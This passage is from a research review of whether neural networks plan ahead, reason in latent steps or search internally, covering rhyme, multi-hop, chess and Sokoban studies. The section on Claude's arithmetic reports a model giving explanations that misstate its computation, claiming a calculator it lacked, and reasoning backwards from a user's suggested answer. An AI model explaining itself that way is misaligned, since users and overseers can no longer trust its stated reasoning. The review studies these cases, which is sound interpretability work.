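This test may not separate the effect of rhyme from that of subject. First lines ending in "-ight" may often be about night and light, so a second line on the same subject could end in "light" for that reason alone. The steered lines partly address this concern because their first line still belonged to the old rhyme family, but the steering vector could encode some of the subject as well as the sound.

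The researchers ran a similar test with questions, steering the models at the question mark from one noun towards another that takes a different article, such as from "eye" to "heart". In all 23 models, this shifted the answers towards the new noun and the choice between "a" and "an" towards the article that matches it. They conclude that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

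Maar and colleagues measured whether steering changed how often each article appeared, while Hanna and Ameisen counted how often the model chose the right one without steering. Steering can change the article even in a model that gets it wrong unaided, so the steering result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that small Qwen-3 models never write "an". The steering vector also contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of questions. If that includes the article, the vector could change "an" to "a" without involving the noun.

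### Does the line prepare for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen also studied couplets and were much less impressed by what they found. They used 985 first lines and looked at Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest of these rhymed about 60% of the time. Its features suggested a procedure that is closer to improvisation than to what Claude did:

1. The model starts the second line with little planning.
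2. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active.
3. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active.
4. The rhyme sound passes to the current position and promotes words that fit.

When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet, the two largest models they steered showed forward planning by producing the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

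But the new words did not seem to make the new rhyme more likely. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, kept steering towards the new rhyme, and let the model finish each one. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both. They take this as a sign that strong backward planning is absent, though the results for the larger models showed slight signs of it.

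Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models does not explain why they disagree, but their tests differed. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the words of the second line could lead to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering. A model steered strongly toward a rhyme in "-ight" can probably find one after almost any beginning, so their test could miss a modest amount of preparation that the other test would detect. However, their test better measures how much the preparation matters when the model writes a couplet, and the effect seems to be small.

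The models showed some planning over short phrases. In a minority of couplets, features for a specific word were active before the model wrote it, such as "night" in "in the night". Boosting such features during ordinary stories sometimes made the model write a phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the model with 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the outputs produced with this boosting contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it.

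### Planning and improvising in one model

Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues applied their two criteria at every word in the line and found no feature that met both. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last position, where cues about the rhyme sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". So a model can apparently improvise the same kind of line that Claude writes, using one of the same candidate words.

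The researchers then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not clearly assign the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second entry, which is index 1 in Python. It wrote a comma after the name of the list, which left room for an instruction ending in "[1]". When they suppressed features that pointed to "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the instruction never appeared and the program failed its test.

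Some of the other cases are less convincing. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, which count balls stacked in a pyramid, the correct formula contains the factor (n+2). The researchers trace the plan for that "2" to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the name of the quantity, and a model of this kind cannot use later words in the prompt when processing earlier ones, so the feature at "find" could not have been planning a formula for tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing it evidently disturbed the program in some other way, which a criterion that only requires the words to change cannot distinguish from disrupting a plan.

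Before instruction tuning, the base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, its features pointed both to "2" and to a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 13 planning tasks and there is some doubt about the labels.

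### The dispute about the line break

Claude's plan for the couplet was at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to test whether the line break contains information about the coming rhyme, and activation patching to test whether the model uses that information there.

The probes predicted the rhyme word about eight tokens ahead on average. In ordinary text, probes could not make useful predictions at that distance. In couplets, the largest model in each family clearly had more information about the rhyme at the line break than at the first word of the second line. This difference generally grew with model size.

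For patching, the researchers used pairs of first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activation at the line break from one run into the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the first line of the run they had copied from. This happened in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B but hardly ever in the other models, although patching the last word of the first line worked well in most of them. Even patching all layers at once at the line break redirected the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% of the time in any other model.

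So most of these models have the rhyme available at the line break but do not use it from there. The line break may hold this information only because it attends to the rhyme word just before it, while later positions attend to that word directly.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word is effective in the early layers but stops working around layer 30 of 62, about where patching the line break starts to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to carry the rhyme from that word to the line break. When the researchers changed only the information these heads copied between the two positions, they redirected 57% of the lines, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Random sets of heads had no effect.

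These figures come from five pairs of prompts, and the 63% has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. But a separate steering experiment with more data showed the same pattern. It also matches the results of Maar and colleagues, whose steering vectors had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mattered mostly near the end of the second.

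*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported that Claude's single planning position also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The July 2026 version corrects this, reporting that the position that mattered was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and that the line break had no causal effect in either model.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) later tested the claim more thoroughly, trying the edit at every token in four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, with several open transcoders. The edit worked only at or right next to the end of the prompt. This is weak evidence about planning, because random features also had the most influence there, where an edit has a direct path to the next word.

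In these prompts, the model only had to supply the final word, so Jacopin also let models write the whole line after an edit at the line break. The injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. The edit was strong enough to affect the output, but these features seem to make the model write the word immediately rather than end the line with it. The method selects features by the words they promote, so it could miss a plan that the model stores in some other form.

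A final experiment avoided that problem by patching the complete activation at the line break. It redirected 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Jacopin presents this as a limit on how far the result for Claude generalises, not as a refutation of it.

### How much of this is a real disagreement?

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | Main result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
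| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Last word and earlier words both change |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line, or line break | Last word works in all; line break has a pronounced effect in two sizes of Gemma |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | End of the first line | Rhyme changes in larger models; little sign that the line prepares for it |
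| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any earlier feature that points to the rhyme | Improvisation |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line, or line break | Line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Four open models, up to 2.6B | Every token | Line break has no effect |

Much of the conflict is about terminology. Maar and colleagues report nearly the same results as Ma and Rui. Changes at the last word of the first line affect the rhyme in most models, but changes at the line break affect it in very few. Maar and colleagues call this universal planning, while Ma and Rui say that most models have no active planning site at the line break.

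It is hard to test for a plan at the last word of the first line because the model has to rhyme with that word. Changing its activations from "brick" towards "pain" is a lot like changing the prompt, so a model that improvised the second line and looked back for the rhyme only at the end would also switch to "-ain". The case for planning therefore rests on the words between the edited word and the new rhyme. The evidence from all 23 models supports the modest claim that the rhyme sound has some influence on those words. A model could show this influence without having picked a particular rhyme word in advance, by leaning towards phrases that often come before "-ain" words.

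The experiment on Claude avoids this difficulty. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so the required sound stayed the same when the model switched from one to the other. The model must therefore have represented the specific word at the line break. Swapping two words that share a rhyme would be a stricter test for the open models than switching to another rhyme family, wherever the researchers made the change.

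A negative result at the line break is also limited evidence. The patch leaves the original rhyme word in place, and later tokens can attend to it directly. If a model stored its plan at that word, patching the line break would miss it. The studies also edit slightly different tokens, because Qwen and Llama models treat the comma and the line break as one token, while Gemma models treat them as two. The dispute about the line break is therefore mostly about where a model stores the information, and resolving it would not show whether the model plans.

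Two teams that tested Qwen3 models for backward planning disagree about whether the models choose the earlier words of a couplet's second line to lead to its rhyme. Running both tests on the same couplets would show how much of the difference comes from hiding the first line.

### Why a model might plan in one task and not in another

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model needs a separate way of preparing for each kind of word. The mechanism that chooses "an" before "accountant" doesn't help the model write a couplet. A model would therefore learn to plan only after it had used up simpler ways to improve its predictions, and it would start with the cases where planning is common and useful.

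Ordinary training may also put little pressure on a model to plan. During this training, the model always sees the correct earlier words, even where it would have written something else. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. When models learn from their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, a bad early choice can spoil what follows. Models with a lot of such training might plan more, but none of these rhyme studies tests this directly.

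How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's computation on the prompt has in common with its later activations. When the model produced strings that follow the rules of an artificial grammar, the overlap was mostly with activations for the next few tokens. When it had to find a path through a graph, the overlap stayed comparatively strong for tokens further ahead. This correlation doesn't show what the model uses, but it fits the idea that models look ahead when they need to in order to choose the next token.

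*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) had a model write sentences of a set length that ended in a word given in the prompt, such as ten words ending in "telescope". For lengths below 11 words, nearly all of the sentences were exactly as long as requested. The model must have used the final word to guide the sentence, but it did not have to choose that word and could look it up in the prompt at any time. A couplet is harder because the prompt supplies only a sound. A prompt for an explanation supplies even less, since the model has to find the reasons as well as the words.

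## Do models work out the steps of an explanation before writing them?

A model can plan a rhyme by choosing one word in advance, but an explanation usually has several steps. To work out an explanation before writing it, a model must compute the intermediate results internally. There is now good evidence that models do this, at least for short chains of steps. But in some of the cases that researchers have traced most closely, the models don't report those results in their answers.

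### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In a two-hop question, the answer depends on a linking fact that the question leaves out. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first identify Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. It could also go directly from Dallas to Austin, because the two names often appear together in its training text.

Lindsey and colleagues traced this completion in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same transcoder they used for rhymes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming group both activated features that promote "Austin". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the capital-naming group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming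 group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers then replaced the intermediate step by suppressing the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activating "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Neither California nor Sacramento appears in the prompt, so later layers must have used the inserted "California" features to find the capital.

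This is good evidence of a latent step that affects the answer. But the traced path also included direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined the two-step route with a shortcut based on association.

### When the first step comes too late

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Sohee Yang and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The models often identified the singer, Stevie Wonder (the first hop), but there was less evidence that they used this to find his mother (the second hop).

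Eden Biran and colleagues, also in 2024, located the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones. They copied activations from a late layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This suggests that a model can identify Wonder only after it has passed the layers that could retrieve facts about his family, and a single pass cannot go back to them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more general version of this problem, in which models often retrieve the linking fact correctly but higher layers don't use it.

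A correct answer doesn't prove that a model worked out the intermediate steps, because it may have used a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" just because it associates the country with the actress. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

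Testing models on invented facts rules out such associations. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including GPT-4o, trained on invented facts could not combine two of them without writing out the steps, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The successes are strong evidence of latent reasoning, because no training text contained the combination. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model may store facts from a short additional training run differently from those it met many times in its original training.

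Some models fail even when they don't have to recall anything. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), models read a prompt that listed three people's birth years and matched each of three other people to one of them born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of one of the other three. None of the 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens reliably did better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time.

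### How many steps recent models can take

Larger models have improved a lot. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a test from natural facts that rarely occur together. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to find 86 and then radon, and it must answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right. Two newer models did much better, especially when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question as filler:

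| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. On one three-hop question, Gemini correctly named the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

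Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so he wrote the start of its answer for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning took place without appearing in the response, but the Claude results don't have this problem.

Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the facts for each hop in a table, so that it only had to match entries. When he repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It can therefore follow a chain of four steps, and much of its difficulty with natural facts probably comes from having to recall each fact early enough to use it for the next.

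Models also did better at adding up several separate facts than at following the same number of hops. This fits the depth bound, since only the hops have to happen in sequence.

Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* estimates that, without writing out any reasoning, Opus 4.5 can solve half of the math problems that would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American competition, 3.5 minutes. This time has doubled about every nine months. If that continued, a model released a year later would reach about nine minutes. The human times are rough, because Opus 4.5 estimated them.

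A correct answer still doesn't show which steps produced it. In one test by Hagendorff and Fabi, models had to reply in English if a sum equalled a stated total, and in another language if it did not. The stated total was always wrong by about 20%, so a model could pass by roughly estimating the sum, or by never replying in English. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8% on this test, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect it used a shortcut.

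### What happens during the filler

When Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots in 2023, accuracy did not improve. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but leaves open whether larger models might benefit. Some now do. Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with filler between the question and the answer:

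| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of an unnamed city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler made of dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, also improved when it wrote the filler itself.

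To see what the models computed, the researchers used a logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer directly into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The first number typically appeared in the activations at the first few dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

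The researchers then tested whether the answer depended on these numbers. They copied what the model had stored at the dots for one question to the dots for another question that differed in only one of the two numbers. The answer to the first question rose from 88th to 18th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where that number was readable produced 93% of this effect, while the other 41 positions had little influence.

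The transplant rarely changed the answer outright. In a simpler task with one recalled fact, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. So the activations at the filler contribute to the answer but don't determine it alone, which makes sense because the original question is still in the model's context.

Filler seems to work differently from written reasoning. On the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler gives a model more room for parallel work and more chances to retrieve a fact, but it cannot feed a result from a late layer back into an early one.

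A model can compute one thing while writing meaningful text about another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. When they applied a refined version of the logit lens partway through the word "crookedly", it showed "nine" in the middle layers, "seven" in later ones and the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. The model had done two steps of arithmetic that did not appear in the text.

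### Knowing which steps a solution needs

An explanation should include only the necessary steps. Suppose we are given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and need to find Y. A good solution gives the steps for X and then Y, without mentioning E. To write it, a model must somehow determine that X is needed and E is not.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small 12-layer model from scratch on artificial problems of this kind. The problems described quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, with the sentences in random order. The training solutions contained only the necessary steps. The model solved 99% of new problems of the same difficulty and almost never computed a quantity it didn't need.

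The researchers tested whether the model could tell which quantities were necessary before it wrote its first sentence. They cut the text off after the question, added a description of one quantity, and trained a probe to predict from the activations at the end of that description whether the solution needed that quantity. The probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations, the most in the model's training data, and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23. The same kind of probe did much worse on a model with random weights, so training the probe does not alone explain its accuracy.

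Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has the full list of necessary quantities before it begins, which goes slightly further than the evidence. The added description gives the model extra tokens, which it could use to work out whether that particular quantity matters. The result shows that the model can determine whether a quantity matters without writing a solution, but not that it had already done so for every quantity.

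The model's mistakes give further support. When the researchers changed which quantity a problem asked for, the model sometimes included needless quantities in a correct solution. In one set of harder problems, the model included 1,280 of these, and the probe had wrongly classified about 80% of them as necessary before the model wrote its first sentence. But the researchers did not edit the activations to see whether the solution would change, so this remains a correlation.

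The probe concerns only which steps the model will write, not the numbers in them. Another of their probes tracked the numbers, but it treated any quantity not yet computed in the text as unknown, so it could not detect a number the model had worked out early. In Kudo and colleagues' experiments, most values formed only while the model was writing. A model might therefore start with an outline of its solution and fill in the values as it goes.

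It is unclear how far this applies to general-purpose models. The training solutions contained no unnecessary steps, so the model was under strong pressure to work out which steps were needed before writing them. Ordinary text often contains unnecessary steps, and a model that learns from it can write something useless and correct itself later.

### Deliberate preparation or a useful by-product?

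Ye and colleagues also found that, before reaching the question, the model represented how quantities depended on one another, including quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. The model seems to prepare for steps it may never need. It is useful here to distinguish pre-caching, which is computation that serves later words, from breadcrumbs, which help later words only by accident. Wu, Morris and Levine, in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, measured the difference by changing how models learn.

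In normal training, an error at a late token also changes how the model processes earlier tokens, because the late token reads their activations. Let $\theta_i$ stand for the model's weights as it uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for its prediction error at position $j$. The training signal is the sum

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms where $j$ equals $i$ improve the prediction at the current position, while those where $j$ is greater than $i$ reward the model for computing something at position $i$ that will help later. "Myopic" training leaves out the terms where $j$ is greater than $i$. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never shapes those activations for later use. If it predicts much worse than a normal model, preparing for later positions must improve the normal model's predictions.

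The researchers first built a task in which preparing ahead helps. The model read a series of random numbers, and at some positions it had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. It could compute and store each sine as it read the number, then add up the ten results, or it could compute all ten sines at the end. The error was between 0.003 and 0.1 with normal training and around 1 or higher with myopic training, close to the 1.26 that a model would get by always answering zero. With normal training, the model learned to prepare even when only 1% of positions required the sum.

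Ordinary text gave a very different result. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and measured their prediction error, where lower is better:

| Version | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Normal training | 3.28 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the error by 2.05 in the normal model and by 1.93 in the myopic model, which was not trained to prepare for later words. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the normal model's benefit from context.

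This is good evidence that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs, but weaker evidence about explanations. The training passages were only 64 tokens long, and the myopic model fell further behind as the preceding text got longer. An average over ordinary text can also hide a large effect in the few places that require several steps. Tests on multiplication suggested that models need pre-caching to use filler tokens. Larger models also rely more on pre-caching, so the small gap in GPT-2 probably understates how much today's models prepare.

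### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Even if a model has computed steps in advance, its explanation may describe different ones. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. Their tracing showed two main routes, which operate in parallel:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92.
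- The other finds the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table indicates that the sum ends in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer, which neither could give alone.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the standard school method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes. The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But it leaves out the estimate, and the traced computation contains no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens.

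The tracing method misses some of the computation, so it cannot rule out carrying. The evidence that the model uses the last-digit route is stronger, because the same feature is active in very different contexts. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication, 1995, from the volume number and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

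The model's reply would be a post-hoc rationalisation as an account of the computation, even if "how did you get that?" is taken as a request for a standard method. Taking the question that way could make the reply a reasonable answer, and so less misleading in conversation.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the addition example, the explanation came after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also compared three cases in which Claude wrote its reasoning first. Each time, the model had to find an intermediate value and multiply it by 5.

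When the intermediate value was the square root of 0.64, the model computed it from the square root of 64, as it wrote in its reasoning. When the value was the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation, so it was probably guessing.

In the third case, the user asked for the same cosine and added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The traced path ran backwards from the user's answer. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted 0.8. The model had derived the intermediate value from the suggested answer, then presented it as a step towards that answer.

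Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. The researchers also varied the user's suggestion. In the cosine problem, the reasoning consistently ended at the answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model always calculated the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

Little in the written text looks suspicious. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like a sensible rounding. The written steps also follow from one another, and a reader who saw only the 0.8 would conclude the answer was 4. A rationalisation like this could produce the indirect effect Zaman and Srivastava measured.

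This case comes close to a precomputed explanation, because the model derived a reason internally before writing it, and that internal result determined what it wrote. But the model derived the reason from the answer, much as Claude chose "like a" to suit "rabbit". So finding a reason in the activations before the model writes it doesn't show that the reason led to the answer. To show that, a researcher also has to find out where the reason came from.

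The example is artificial, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Their method also does not show why the model used the hint, because it does not trace what determines where the model attends.

### Where the stated reasons come from

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch in the addition example to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition through separate processes. It learns to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1, but it learns to add by developing whatever internal computation improves its predictions. Nobody has written a description of that computation for the model to imitate, and training on either task doesn't require the explanation to draw on it.

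Even a correct explanation can therefore be produced separately from the steps behind the answer. If Claude wrote that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, this would match one of the routes it used. But it could write the same sentence by reading "Dallas" in the prompt again and recalling both facts, without using the "Texas" activations that led to its answer.

A researcher could help separate these possibilities by replacing "Texas" with "California" only while the model produces its answer, which would then be "Sacramento", and afterwards asking the model why it gave that answer. An explanation that draws on the earlier step should mention California, while one made up anew from the prompt should place Dallas in Texas, contradicting the model's answer.

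## Has search been found inside neural networks?

When Claude works out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, each result leads to the next. A hidden search also needs several candidates, a value for each, and a choice that depends on how the values compare. A small network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban comes closest to this. Chess networks and transformers trained on graphs show parts of the process. There is much less evidence for search in pretrained language models, and it consists mainly of traces of answers that a model could have given but didn't.

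### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves and a separate program searches through their consequences. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. Even so, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can look for information about a move at the square where the piece lands.

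They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' turns.

For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing one piece, so that Leela preferred a different move. They then copied the activation at one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. Doing this in layer 10 at the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

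The network scores the knight move using the activations at the knight's old and new squares, so information about the rook at h4 must reach one of them. One attention head in layer 12 often carries such information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

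Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Dozens of them attend along the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles where the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. They did the same for knights and bishops. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for a different piece made little difference.

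A simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, because the future move can be decoded from the network, it affects the present choice, and part of the mechanism linking the two is known. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with a single best line of play, and they state that they did not test whether Leela compares several lines. A network could follow one promising line and, if it fails, fall back on a safe move without examining a second line.

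### Two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested Leela on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Leela gave each first move a probability of about half. Patching the square where one line's third move would land often made Leela more likely to start the other line. The head in layer 12 seemed to carry information within each line separately.

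This is closer to evaluating and selecting, because the support for each first move depends on something further along its own line. The rise in A's probability is little extra evidence, since the probabilities of all moves sum to one and anything that weakens B will strengthen A. The patched square might also hold a value, such as "this ends in checkmate", or only a familiar arrangement of pieces that makes the first move look good. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

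A chess search also has to consider the opponent's replies. Probes could decode these replies from Leela's activations, but patching a square involved only in the opponent's move had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in such puzzles may be too obvious to matter. The player's own later moves did matter, up to the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh.

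### Solutions that the network finds and discards

The network may represent a correct line internally and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela and read off a preferred move after every layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the output. They used the earlier study's selection criteria to collect 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it "forgot" in this way.

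The earlier tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, which is evidence against the explanation that look-ahead fails in them. The third move's square was still unusually important, the head in layer 12 still carried information from it, and a probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

The late layers gave more weight to safety and increasingly favoured quieter moves, whereas most of the forgotten solutions involved giving up a piece. When the researchers steered layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved, so the preference for safety is sometimes right.

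Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. The researchers compared this estimate after the correct move and after the move Leela ranked highest. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move led to the position with the higher estimate. In those cases, a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have chosen correctly. The network that picks the move does not reliably do this in its single pass, although it contains much of the information needed.

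Leela's move thus seems to depend on both look-ahead and general habits of play, and the habits can override the look-ahead. The same could be true of a language model. If so, a model could answer wrongly even after a successful internal search, and finding a search would not prove that the search determined the answer.

### Plans that grow and compete in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied a kind of network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which learns the game from rewards and has no built-in model of what each move will do. Its three layers run three times before every move, and it keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It can therefore apply the same routine to a plan repeatedly, which a standard transformer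 cannot do within a single pass.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Over repeated passes, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an obvious but unworkable route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

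To try to change the plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as "never" and point towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along a long route in 56% to 81%. Vectors from random probes succeeded in at most about a third of cases.

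Bush and colleagues count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They give quantitative evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. Their evidence that it evaluates plans consists of examples in which a poor plan gives way to a better one, but a process that just kept extending paths until one fitted might produce the same examples.

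Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and traced the process through the weights of a similar network. Its state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. Many channels stand for a direction, so a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

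1. It starts short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
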